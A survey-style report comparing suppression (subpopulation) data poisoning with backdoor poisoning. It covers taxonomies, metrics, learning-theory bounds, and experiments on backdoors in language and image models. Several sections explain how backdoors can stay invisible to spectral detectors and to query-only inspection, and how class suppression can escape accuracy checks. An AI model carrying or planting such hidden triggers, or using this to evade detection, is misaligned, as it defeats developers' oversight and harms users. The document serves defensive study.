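# Data poisoning that stops a model learning a pattern compared with data poisoning that installs a backdoor

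## The two attacks and the measures used to compare them

Data poisoning means adding to or altering a machine learning model's training data to change what the model learns. An attacker may use it to stop the model from learning to recognise a class of images, a group of people, a concept, or everything in a particular dataset. The literature has no settled name for this, so this report calls it a "suppression attack". An attacker may instead use poisoning to install a backdoor, which is behaviour planted in training that appears only when an input contains a trigger, such as a particular mark or phrase. Some researchers call a backdoor a Trojan.

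Data poisoning predates the current generation of neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack, on software that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006, and an attack on spam filters to 2008. BadNets, an attack on image classifiers, introduced backdoors in neural networks in 2017.

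### How a classifier learns, and how outsiders reach its data

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Its developers train it on labelled examples, each pairing an input (a photograph, a review, a row in a table) with its class. For each input, the model produces a probability for every class, and a loss function measures the gap between those probabilities and the true label as a single number. At each training step, the computer draws a random batch of examples and adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on that batch fastest. It repeats this step many thousands of times. The developers then evaluate the model on a test set of examples it has not seen.

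This training procedure does not check whether a label is true or whether a person would think a feature relevant. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) formally describes a learner that minimises the loss over the clean training set and the attacker's poisoned set together. The poisoned examples therefore affect the parameters in the same way as the clean ones. If enough pictures of one kind of cat are labelled "dog", the model with the lowest loss will classify such cats as dogs. Similarly, when a small mark repeatedly appears with the same label, the model with the lowest loss will use the mark as evidence for that label.

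Outsiders can often add examples to large training sets because the data comes from more sources than anyone can vet. Jagielski and colleagues point to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model whose training data included web pages that at least three Reddit users had interacted with, and to Google's word-prediction models, which learn from Android phones. A person with a few accounts or phones could contribute to either. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguishes three situations. A developer may train a model from scratch on outside data, fine-tune a downloaded pretrained model on outside data, or, if short of computing power, hand the whole job to a third party and never see the training data actually used. In the third case, the developer can still check the finished model's accuracy on private validation data, so a dishonest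 supplier has to deliver a model that scores well.

Attackers do not always control the labels. Vassilev and colleagues note that anyone can submit a file to a malware-sharing platform, but its label may then come from antivirus signatures or another outside process. An attacker who can't set the labels has to use clean-label poisoning, which changes only the content of examples, usually too slightly for a person to notice, and leaves their labels correct. Label flipping instead gives examples wrong labels without changing their content. Researchers have built clean-label versions of both suppression attacks and backdoors. The original BadNets attack changed both content and labels.

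### Target and collateral damage

Jagielski and colleagues describe every poisoning attack using two distributions of inputs. The attacker wants the model to fail on the target distribution and to keep its original performance on the collateral distribution. In these terms, the main attacks differ only in which inputs each distribution contains.

| Attack | Target: where the model should fail | Collateral: where it should work as before |
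|---|---|---|
| Availability | All ordinary inputs | None |
| Targeted | A few specific inputs, known to the attacker in advance | All other ordinary inputs |
| Subpopulation | Ordinary inputs from a chosen group, including ones nobody has yet collected | Ordinary inputs outside the group |
| Backdoor | Ordinary inputs with the trigger added | All ordinary inputs |

A subpopulation is a set of similar inputs within the data. It may be a whole labelled class, part of one class, such as green cars within the class of cars, or a group that spans several classes, such as people in one age band in a dataset labelled only by gender. Formally, the attacker chooses a filter function that returns 1 for members of the subpopulation and 0 for all other inputs.

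Suppression of a class or a group belongs in the subpopulation row. It causes errors on natural, unmodified inputs. Zhao and Lao (2020), in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, give the example of a military image classifier that handles birds and planes correctly and fails only on missiles. A backdoored version of the same classifier would recognise ordinary missiles but misclassify any image that carried the trigger. Cinà and colleagues describe triggers that replace a small patch of the input, triggers blended across the whole input, and triggers that change the input but keep its meaning, such as sunglasses on a face.

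According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of test inputs as well as training data, because someone must add the trigger to those inputs. A suppression attack needs no access after training, but the attacker cannot choose when the model fails. It fails on the chosen group throughout its use, so anyone checking its results for that group can see the failure.

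Target damage is the poisoned model's error rate on the target inputs minus that of a model trained the same way without the poison. Collateral damage is the same difference on the collateral inputs. Jagielski and colleagues compute both on test examples not used to prepare the attack, which shows whether the harm extends to new members of the group. The subtraction matters when the clean model already makes many errors on a group. If it gets 30% of the members wrong, target damage cannot exceed 70 percentage points, even if the poisoned model gets all of them wrong.

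Unlearnable examples are an extreme case of suppression. They are data that someone has altered slightly so that a model trained on them performs badly on ordinary data. The attack suppresses learning from a whole dataset, which puts it in the availability row, and the "attacker" may be the data's owner, who does not want strangers training on it. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) notes that the formulations behind such protective methods resemble those behind attacks meant to reduce overall accuracy.

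### Where suppression falls in the usual taxonomy

Security researchers classify attacks by the security property they violate. In the scheme of Vassilev and colleagues, availability poisoning degrades a model on all inputs until it is useless. Targeted and backdoor poisoning violate integrity instead. The model still works for nearly everyone but produces the attacker's preferred output in selected cases. Targeted poisoning changes predictions on a small number of chosen samples, and backdoor poisoning changes them on samples that contain the trigger.

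An attack that erases one class while sparing the rest does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Vassilev and colleagues categorise subpopulation poisoning as a targeted attack, although they observe that it generalises to every sample in the group, which may be large. Zhao and Lao present their one-class attack as per-class availability poisoning, arguing that integrity and backdoor attacks concern selected instances rather than object classes. They grant, however, that harm to a single class can also count as an extension of targeted poisoning. Both classifications are defensible, because a class can range from a dozen samples, which is close to a list of targets, to half the data, which is close to the whole system.

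Jagielski and colleagues place attacks on a range according to how many inputs the filter selects. An attack is targeted if the filter selects a single input, an availability attack if it selects every input, and a subpopulation attack if it selects anything in between. *Fragile Giants* (2024) uses the same range and stresses that the attacker aims at a distribution rather than isolated points. This range seems the most useful way to place suppression, because an attack's position on it is the share of ordinary inputs the attacker wants to spoil, and that share governs how much accuracy the model loses. A backdoor has no position on the range because no filter over ordinary inputs can select its targets, which exist only once somebody adds the trigger.

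Coarser schemes do not make this distinction. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) divides poisoning into indiscriminate attacks, such as label flipping, and targeted attacks, such as backdoors. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) separates availability attacks, which reduce a model's overall utility, from integrity attacks, which implant targeted behaviours such as backdoors or hidden triggers. In both schemes, a suppression attack that flips labels, leaves overall accuracy nearly intact and uses no trigger fits neither category well, so someone who searches recent surveys for "targeted poisoning" may find mostly work on triggers.

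The finer schemes also have problems. In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) criticize NIST's scheme for placing many attack methods in several categories. NIST's index does list clean-label poisoning under both availability and integrity. Vassilev and colleagues also describe an attack that lowers recall on chosen classes by tampering with the randomness in training. Although its effect is suppression, they class it as model poisoning rather than data poisoning because the attacker changes the training process and leaves the data alone.

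The terms "error-specific" and "error-generic" can have nearly opposite meanings in different papers. Cinà and colleagues call an attack "error-specific" when the attacker wants inputs to land in one particular wrong class, and "error-generic" when any wrong answer will do. By that usage, most backdoors are error-specific and suppression is usually error-generic. Zhao and Lao use "error-specific" for an attack that damages a single victim class, and "error-generic" for one that sends every input to one class the attacker chooses.

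### Clean accuracy and per-class recall

Clean accuracy is the share of all unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Per-class recall is the share of test inputs in one class that the model assigns to that class. Clean accuracy is the average of the per-class recalls, weighted by the number of test inputs in each class, so a model can stop recognizing a class with few test inputs while its clean accuracy falls only slightly.

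Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, defines accuracy as the number of correct predictions, added up over the classes, divided by the size of the test set, and the recall of a class as its correct predictions divided by its number of members. Put the second definition into the first, and accuracy comes out as an average of the recalls, each weighted by its class's share of the test set:

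accuracy = p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + … + pₖRₖ

where p is a class's share, R is its recall and k is the number of classes. Weka's *Micro averages in multi-class classification* (2019), a note on a machine learning program, mentions the same fact in different words: recall "micro-averaged" over the classes is identical to accuracy.

If poison lowers the recall of only one class, accuracy falls by that class's share of the test set multiplied by the fall in its recall. Recall can fall by at most 100 points, so **losing one class lowers accuracy by at most that class's share**.

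In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 images, one class has 300 members, or 3%. A clean model recognises 270 of them, a recall of 90%, and its accuracy over the whole set is also 90%. After poisoning, it recognises 30 of them, a recall of 10%. The 240 additional mistakes lower clean accuracy by 2.4 points, to 87.6%, while recall for that class falls by 80 points. In a balanced test set with ten classes, losing one class completely could lower accuracy by up to ten points, which would be easy to notice. With a thousand classes, it could lower accuracy by at most a tenth of a point.

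Vassilev and colleagues write that standard performance metrics usually reveal availability poisoning, because the degradation is large. Whether they reveal suppression of a small class depends on the metric. Per-class recall shows the full drop. Macro recall, the unweighted average of recall across classes, falls by 8 points in the example if there are ten classes. Precision, the share of inputs assigned to a class that belong there, can fall for a class that receives the misclassified images. If all 240 lost images go to one class that previously collected 270 correct images and 30 incorrect ones, that class's precision falls from 90% to 50%, while its recall stays the same.

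The bound depends on the other classes being unaffected, which may not be true in practice. In general, the fall in clean accuracy equals the group's share times the target damage, plus the remaining share times the collateral damage. In the example, one point of collateral damage would lower accuracy by another 0.97 points, about two fifths of the drop caused by nearly destroying accuracy on the class. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed therefore has good reason to limit damage to the other 97%.

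If the attacker chooses a group smaller than a class, the damage is even harder to see. If the group makes up a tenth of that 3% class, misclassifying all of it lowers the class's recall by at most 10 points and accuracy by at most 0.3 points. All of these comparisons also require a clean model. Researchers train one, but a developer who has only the poisoned model sees a class with 10% recall and has to decide whether the cause is an attack, bad data, or a class that was always hard to learn.

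### Measures that need a trigger, and measures that vary from paper to paper

A successful backdoor can leave clean accuracy and every per-class recall unchanged. In the table above, the backdoor's collateral distribution is all of the ordinary data, so a backdoor with no collateral damage does not reduce clean accuracy, whatever the size of the class the attacker has chosen. Its effect appears only on triggered inputs, and an ordinary test set contains none. A customer who checks a supplier's model against private validation data, as in the outsourcing case of Cinà and colleagues, therefore learns little about backdoors. The same customer could find a missing class by breaking the results down by class, provided the validation data include enough examples of it.

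Defenders who lack triggered inputs have tried trigger reconstruction, which means working out from a trained model which inputs activate its backdoor. This method has no direct counterpart for suppression, because there is no trigger to recover.

The effectiveness of an attack is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of targeted test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Papers define this differently. For a backdoor, it is normally the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Including inputs that already belonged to that class can raise the rate a lot, since a model with no backdoor would assign most of them there anyway. Definitions vary more for suppression. Zhao and Lao report the share of the victim class that the model misclassifies because of the attack, which amounts to the fall in recall. *Understanding Variation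 in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) counts an attack as successful if at least a preset share of the targeted group receives one particular wrong label.

These measures can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose a clean model classifies 90 of a group's 100 members correctly, while a poisoned model classifies only 10 correctly and gives 60 of the others the attacker's chosen label. Target damage is 80 percentage points. The share of the group with the attacker's label is 60%, so the attack succeeds if the threshold is one half and fails if it is three quarters. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* objects that an overall success figure does not show how much harder some target inputs are to attack than others.

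The poisoning rate of an attack is the number of poisoned examples it uses as a share of all training examples. Cinà and colleagues call anything up to 10% small, though 10% of a large dataset is a great many examples. Jagielski and colleagues count relative to the group under attack, so a rate of 1 means one poisoned example for each member of the group in the training data. For a group of 125 images in a training set of 25,000, their rate of 1 means adding 125 images, which is a poisoning rate of about 0.5%, and their rate of 2 is about 1%.

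## What has been proved about each attack

Unlike an experiment, which shows what one attack did to one model, a proof can show how much poison is enough against every learner of a certain kind, or that a defence works whatever the attacker tries. Most proofs about suppression concern the share of corrupted data a learner can withstand, while most proofs about backdoors concern whether a model has the capacity to learn a hidden rule and whether a defender can find it.

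### How much corruption a learner can withstand

The classic result is from Kearns and Li's 1993 paper, *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. The paper uses the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model of learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A PAC learner receives random labelled examples of an unknown rule from a known family of rules. With high probability, it must produce a hypothesis with an error rate below a chosen level ε, whatever the true rule and the distribution of the examples. Kearns and Li added an adversary that supplies each example with a fixed probability and may supply anything. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the data distribution and the learner's internal state.

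Under these conditions, no learner can guarantee an error below ε once the corrupted share of the data reaches ε/(1 + ε). For an error of 1%, the limit is 0.99% corruption, and for an error of 10%, it is 9.1%. More data or computing power does not raise this limit.

The proof uses two worlds that require different classifiers but give the learner the same data. Suppose a classifier has to separate dogs from other animals. In the first world huskies are dogs and wolves are not, and in the second it is the other way round. Whichever animal is a dog makes up 1% of the dogs, and the other makes up 1% of the non-dogs. In the first world, the adversary adds wolves to the pictures labelled "dog" until they are as common there as huskies. Of 10,000 such pictures, about 9,802 then show ordinary dogs, 99 show huskies and 99 show wolves. In the second world, the adversary adds huskies instead, which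 produces the same mixture. The adversary treats the pictures labelled "not dog" in the same way. A hypothesis that gets either animal wrong has an error of at least 1% on one of the two classes, so the learner has to get both right, but it cannot tell from the data which world it is in, even with a larger sample, because the mixture stays the same.

The argument requires a family containing two rules for which there is an input that both accept, an input that both reject, an input that only the first accepts, and an input that only the second accepts. Kearns and Li call such a family "distinct", and every family they study is distinct.

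Kearns and Li measure error separately on positive and negative examples and require both to be below ε, so their guarantee is that recall on each class exceeds 1 − ε. Measuring each class separately suits the study of suppression because, as the class-share bound implies, clean accuracy can stay high despite the damage.

However, the theorem does not show that an attacker can pick any victim. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) points out that classic work of this kind considers an adversary who wants to raise the overall error rate, and does not cover attacks on specific test points. In the proof, Kearns and Li chose a distribution that makes the two rare animals vulnerable.

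*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) restates the limit on tolerable corruption as ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the accepted error, while *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, gives 2ε/(1 + 2ε), which is just under 2% for an error of 1%. In both versions, the limit is roughly proportional to the accepted error.

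Learning also requires more examples as corruption approaches the limit at which learning becomes impossible. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where Δ is the gap between the actual corruption and the limit, and d measures the complexity of the family of rules. Halving the gap quadruples the first term. With ε at 1%, that term is 10,000 examples when corruption is 0.1 percentage points below the limit, and 40,000 when it is 0.05 points below.

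Kearns and Li also show that the limit is not far from what a learner can achieve. If the corrupted share is below ε/4, a rule that nearly minimises disagreements with a large enough sample will, with high probability, have an error below ε. If the family of rules is finite, a learner can find such a rule by trying them all, though this may take impractically long.

Random mistakes do much less harm than malicious ones. Kearns and Li cite Angluin and Laird's earlier result that, for some useful families, an efficient learner can cope with any rate of random label flips below one half. The adversary in the dog example does so much damage with 1% of the data because all its examples concern the same two animals.

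Learners that see only one class tolerate far less corruption. For rules that require several yes-or-no features to have particular values, Kearns and Li prove that a learner with only positive examples, or only negative ones, can reach a target error of ε only if the corruption rate is below ε/(n − 1), where n is the number of features. With 101 features and a target error of 1%, fewer than one example in 10,000 can be corrupted. The result could matter for anomaly detectors, since many train on normal data alone.

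These theorems also depend on which examples the adversary can corrupt. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "malicious" noise, which corrupts a random subset of the examples, from "nasty" noise, for which the adversary chooses the subset. Someone who adds pages to a web-scraped dataset is closer to the malicious model, because the honest examples remain a random sample. An insider who can overwrite chosen records is closer to the nasty model, and could delete the few honest huskies.

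### Learners that decide group by group

Jagielski and colleagues prove a result that looks more like a real suppression attack, although it applies to a much simpler learner. Their data fall into k non-overlapping groups. The learner knows which group each input belongs to and only has to learn which of two labels to give each group. It is "locally dependent", meaning that it decides each group's label using only the training labels in that group, and it picks the majority label. For any training set of n examples, some attack that adds at most n/k examples makes the learner return its original classifier with probability below one half.

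The proof uses the fact that the smallest of k groups has at most n/k members. If the attacker adds a copy of each member of this group with the opposite label, the group has equally many examples with each label, and nothing in the data shows which set is genuine.

When the groups differ in size, n/k greatly overstates how many poisoned examples the attacker needs. Jagielski and colleagues therefore also show that if the smallest group makes up a share α of the distribution, fewer than 2αn poisoned examples are very likely to suffice. In their example, with 1,000 training examples, five groups and a smallest share of 1%, this bound is 20 poisoned examples, compared with 200 from n/k.

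In both proofs, the attacker uses about one poisoned example for each genuine member of the group, as with the 99 wolves that cancelled 99 huskies. If the dataset grows tenfold and the group keeps its share, the attacker needs ten times as many poisoned examples.

It is less clear how many real systems decide locally. Jagielski and colleagues cite work by Vitaly Feldman, who showed that nearest-neighbour classifiers, mixture models and linear models with more parameters than they need do so, and conjectured that neural networks do too. Their own experiments only partly support the conjecture. If a network simply followed the majority label within a group, two poisoned examples for every genuine one would reduce the group's accuracy to zero, but no group they attacked fell that far. The networks presumably also learn from similar examples outside the group.

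The impossibility result covers only fully automated defences. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a diverse validation set, carefully annotated by people, could reveal an attack in progress, provided the developers know which groups to check.

### When a model has room for a backdoor

A model with a backdoor must fit the ordinary data and follow the attacker's rule on inputs with the trigger. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), Manoj and Blum study when a family of classifiers contains one that does both. They assume that some classifier in the family labels everything correctly, that the two classes are roughly balanced, and that the learner picks a classifier with the fewest errors on its training data. A valid trigger must leave the true label unchanged; for example, a spam message with an extra character is still spam.

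Their central quantity, "memorization capacity", is how many separate sets of inputs a family of classifiers can label in any way while still agreeing with the true classifier on ordinary data with probability 1. These sets must lie where ordinary data practically never fall. The capacity cannot exceed the family's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a standard measure of complexity equal to the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible combination.

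Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor meeting their criteria exists if and only if the capacity, counted over the sets that the available triggers can produce, is at least one. With a capacity of k, an attacker can install k backdoors at once.

One example concerns rules that label points on the line from 0 to 1 and can switch between two labels a limited number of times. If the true rule has four switches and the learner may use ten, six are spare. An exception at a single point uses two, one to change the label and one to change it back, so the capacity is at least three. For linear classifiers, if the data have d features but vary in only s independent directions, the capacity is at least d − s, because the classifier's behaviour in the unused directions does not affect its accuracy. When the data fill a convex region in every direction, however, linear classifiers through the origin have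 a capacity of zero, and a backdoor is impossible.

The amount of poisoned data needed to install a backdoor depends on the desired success rate and the VC dimension, but not on the amount of clean data, so the poisoning rate can shrink towards zero as the clean dataset grows. To suppress a fixed share of a class in the same error-minimising learner, an attacker has to corrupt a fixed share of the data. This follows from Kearns and Li's result, by which the learner keeps its error on each class below ε as long as less than ε/4 of the data is corrupt. The guarantee doesn't protect against backdoors because it covers only errors on ordinary inputs.

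Manoj and Blum also prove that defence is possible when the learner knows which kinds of trigger to expect. The learner can use adversarial training, which means training to classify every example correctly even after any of those triggers is applied. With enough data, it will either obtain a classifier that resists the backdoor or find that no classifier fits, which shows that the dataset is corrupt. In a trial on handwritten digits, the training loss under this method rose with the share of poisoned examples. Manoj and Blum also show that, if no more than a modest share of the data is poisoned, learning a backdoor-resistant classifier is statistically almost equivalent to filtering enough poisoned examples out of the training set, so an algorithm for either task yields an algorithm for the other.

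### How the poisoning rate, the trigger and the clean data interact

Capacity determines whether a backdoor can exist, but not how much it harms clean accuracy. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) derives upper and lower bounds on a poisoned model's errors on clean and triggered inputs. In its main setting, each training example has a probability ρ of receiving a fixed trigger and the attacker's label. The paper defines an attack as successful if both errors are of the same order as a clean model's error on clean data.

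Each upper bound has two parts. One is the model's ordinary error on the poisoned mixture, divided by 1 − ρ for clean inputs and by ρ for triggered inputs, where ρ is the poisoning rate. At a rate of 1%, the clean bound multiplies that error by 1.01 and the triggered bound multiplies it by 100. At 50%, both multiply it by 2. Too little poison therefore leaves the backdoor unreliable, and too much can harm clean accuracy.

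This is compatible with Manoj and Blum's fixed number of poisoned examples. If the ordinary error is proportional to 1/n, where n is the size of the training set, dividing it by ρ gives a quantity that depends on nρ, the number of poisoned examples.

The other part of the bound reflects the overlap between triggered inputs and ordinary data, and more data cannot remove it. When triggered inputs look like ordinary ones, the model receives conflicting labels for similar inputs, and no classifier can satisfy both. The model can treat triggered inputs separately, with little loss of clean accuracy, if they lie far from ordinary data. Even a tiny trigger can separate them enough if the clean data vary in only some of the possible directions, which agrees with Manoj and Blum's result about unused directions.

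The bounds assume one fixed trigger, a continuous loss function, and clean data that thin out steadily in every direction from the centre of each class. Under these assumptions, the danger of an attack depends on the poisoning rate, the trigger and the clean data together, so the poisoning rate alone is a poor measure of it.

### Installing a trigger rule amounts to learning it

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only influence the labels of training data cannot install a backdoor that works like a digital signature, which is easy to produce with a secret key and practically impossible to forge without it. With such a backdoor, the attacker could keep producing new triggers, and the defender could never work out the rule behind them, even after seeing many of them. The argument has five steps.

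1. A trigger rule divides all inputs into triggers and non-triggers. The attacker draws inputs from some distribution, labels them according to the rule, and trains a model on them. Nothing else about the training depends on the rule.
2. Suppose the attack works. The model then produces the attacker's output on nearly all new triggers and on almost no other inputs.
3. The whole procedure has taken in labelled examples of a rule and produced something that predicts the rule on new inputs. That is the definition of a learner, and its error is no larger than the greater of the backdoor's two error rates.
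4. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and obtain an equally accurate copy of the rule.
5. If no efficient learner exists for a rule, the attacker's procedure cannot be one either, so the attacker cannot install that rule through labels.

A secret key does not change the conclusion. If the key is part of the model's input, a defender with full access can read it. If it is in the model's weights, it got there through the labels, and the same argument applies.

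The second step requires that the model not give the attacker's output on non-triggers. A model that gives that output on every input has a perfect attack success rate if the rate is measured only on triggers, but it has not learned any rule.

Kaneko ran three experiments on four instruction-tuned language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2). In each run, the attacker and defender fine-tuned the same base model and received equal numbers of labelled examples. The defender trained its model to answer yes or no to whether an input was a trigger, rather than repeating the attacker's training, so the experiments tested a different learner from the one in the proof.

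The first experiment used sequences of 16 numbers and two secret rules of the same mathematical form. The learnable rule depended on a single position. The hard rule combined all positions in a way that gradient descent cannot learn. Each model's score is the average of its accuracy on triggers and its accuracy on non-triggers, so guessing scores 50%. The table gives the range of scores across the four models.

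| Triggers in the attacker's data | Learnable rule: attacker | Learnable rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% | 49–51% | 49–51% |
| 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% | 48–51% | 49–51% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% | 49–52% | 50–52% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The attacker and defender improved together on the learnable rule, but neither did better than guessing on the hard rule. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models still separated triggers from non-triggers in their own training data with 82 to 87% accuracy under the hard rule, because they had memorised many of the examples without learning the rule.

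In the second experiment, Kaneko made the rule more complex by raising the number of elements that had to appear together in the input from one to ten. Kaneko measured how many examples each side needed to reach 95% accuracy, testing sample sizes that increased roughly threefold at each step. The attacker never needed more examples than the defender, and their medians were never more than one step apart.

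In the third experiment, Kaneko adapted three published attacks, whose triggers are sentence structure, writing style and statistical patterns of words. The attacker's average accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90% respectively, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but that did not make their rules harder to learn from examples.

In practice, the main difficulty is getting those examples. The theorem assumes the defender has a representative, correctly labelled sample of triggers and non-triggers. Kaneko suggests that triggers could come from adversarial testing or from analysis after an incident, but concedes that an attacker can make them rare. Kaneko also used an existing trigger-reconstruction tool to propose inputs, and labelled them by the poisoned model's behaviour. With these examples, the defender did as well as before on rules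 with one or two elements, but generally needed a sample one step larger for rules with three to eight. With ten elements, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

The proof also covers less than the title might suggest. It applies to poisoning in which information about the rule enters only through labels, which includes most backdoor attacks on language models. It excludes training inputs that the attacker has optimised against the rule (a technique that some clean-label attacks use), tampering with the randomness in training, direct edits to the weights, and models that consult an outside server. The defender needs full access to the model and must know the training procedure. The defender then obtains the rule, but detecting that a model has a backdoor and removing it are separate problems.

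### Backdoors from attackers who control training

An attacker who controls the training can do much more. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can use a digital signature scheme to add a backdoor to any model. Someone who can only query the backdoored model cannot feasibly find any input on which it differs from the original. They also prove that, for certain algorithms that learn from randomly generated features, a trainer who tampers only with the random numbers can plant a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone who has the architecture, weights and training data. Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions.

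These findings are consistent with Kaneko's, because the secret enters the model through the training randomness or a direct modification, not through the labels. An outsider who contributes pages to a web-scraped dataset doesn't have the access needed to do this, but a company that a developer hires to train the model does. In that case, the proofs give the developer no reason to be reassured by inspecting the finished model.

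*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender an easier task than judging the whole model. The defender only has to judge whether one particular input is activating a backdoor. In the paper's game, the attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original classifier. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker chooses a second classifier that differs from the original on the trigger but on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either the original classifier with a random input or the altered classifier with the trigger, and has to say which.

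With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of failure is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, up to the 50% that guessing would give. To achieve this, the defender uses the suspect model to label small batches of random inputs, trains a new predictor on each batch, and has the predictors vote on the suspicious input. Because the original and altered classifiers rarely differ, most batches get the same labels the original would have given, and the vote usually recovers the original answer. If the suspect model disagrees with the vote, the defender rejects the input.

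An efficient defence exists for every family of rules that is efficiently learnable. For decision trees of moderate size on uniformly distributed inputs, the defender can work without learning anything, by flagging inputs that end up unusually deep in the tree, because a special case for one rare input requires many branches. For polynomial-size circuits, a family broad enough to contain practically any efficient computation, no efficient defence exists under certain cryptographic assumptions, because the attacker can scramble the circuit so thoroughly that an efficient defender cannot detect the special case. Kaneko observes that a poisoning attacker cannot use this result, because it requires the attacker to choose the altered function directly.

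Defence in this game is possible only because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, they could make the original and altered classifiers look the same. The strategy also needs ε to be much smaller than one over the VC dimension. That is plausible for a backdoor, but a model that has lost a class making up 1% of its inputs differs from the original on about 1% of them, so ε is about 0.01. For a family with a VC dimension in the hundreds or more, the theorem then guarantees the defender little or nothing beyond guessing.

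### A warning sign that appears too late

Some detectors look for directions in which a small change to the input has an unusually large effect on the model's loss. A strong backdoor can create such a direction, aligned with the trigger. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026, International Conference on Machine Learning) proves that a backdoor can be effective before this direction becomes visible.

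The proof concerns kernel ridge regression, a method that predicts from weighted similarities to the training examples and serves as a mathematical model of very wide neural networks. Granziol assumes that the poisoned examples form a tight cluster and dominate the model's behaviour at the trigger. Under these assumptions, the backdoor's effect at first grows in proportion to the number of poisoned examples, then levels off. The warning sign, measured as curvature of the loss, grows with the square of the effect, so a backdoor at a tenth of its full strength produces a hundredth of the full signal.

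The curvature signal also depends on the distance between the triggered test input and the poisoned training examples. For the similarity function Granziol mainly studies, halving a short distance cuts the curvature to a quarter but barely weakens the backdoor. As the distance approaches zero, the curvature vanishes while the backdoor keeps working, which does not happen in linear models.

Deep networks seem to produce these short distances themselves. One network was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with 1% of the data poisoned. Adding the trigger to images from other classes reduced their average distance from the centre of the attacker's class, measured in the network's internal features, to 20 to 30% of its value without the trigger. Granziol concludes that such backdoors are provably invisible to spectral detectors, which look for this curvature. A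 detector that examines the training data or the internal features could still find them.

Granziol also studies a defence that penalises the model during training for being too sensitive to its inputs. In the kernel model, a stronger penalty always reduces the capacity to fit data, poisoned or clean. The table shows results for deep networks trained on images with standard random cropping and flipping, with 2% of the training data poisoned. Attack success is the share of test images containing the trigger on which the backdoor worked, and an epoch is one pass through the training data.

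| Penalty | Clean accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Clean accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| Middle | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| Strongest | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

After 90 epochs, raising the penalty from weakest to strongest almost eliminated the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy by 5.7 points. Longer training recovered 3.9 of those points but also restored most of the backdoor. Granziol sees some improvement in the trade-off from longer training, though the improvement in the table is small. At about 82% attack success, clean accuracy was 1.4 points higher after 450 epochs than after 90. At about 79% clean accuracy, attack success was nearly the same, 70.7% against 72.0%.

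The paper's conclusion is that no defence can eliminate poisoning without some loss of expressive power, but the theorem covers only the sensitivity penalty. Other defences may not require the same loss. The accuracy figures are also averages over all classes, so they would not show it if a smoother model lost the most accuracy on the small or unusual groups that a suppression attack would target.

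### Learnable rules, confusion, and the limits of worst-case proofs

A backdoor has to work on triggered inputs that were not in the training data, so the model must learn a rule. Kaneko proved that labels alone cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn. Kearns and Li's adversary only has to make two answers look equally plausible, which does not require the model to learn anything.

With the hard rule in Kaneko's first experiment, models trained with 10,000 triggers gave the attacker's response to between 8 and 30% of triggers, depending on the model, and to almost the same share of non-triggers. The backdoor failed because the attacker could not control when the response appeared, but the models still misbehaved on many inputs that they should have handled normally.

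An attacker who wants to suppress one group and spare everyone else has to do more than confuse the model. A model that fails only on members of that group has, in effect, learned where the group ends. Jagielski and colleagues note that the attacker has to choose a group the model can separate from the rest, or the damage will spread. By Kaneko's reasoning, a defender with enough labelled examples could learn that boundary too. The examples would be easier to get than triggers, because they are ordinary inputs with correct labels, which a developer can collect without suspecting an attack.

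These results don't show how often real models fail. Kearns and Li's limit applies to a learner that must succeed on every possible distribution, including one built to defeat it, whereas a developer has only one dataset. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* describes algorithms for linear classifiers that withstand more malicious noise than a general-purpose method when the data are known to follow certain regular distributions.

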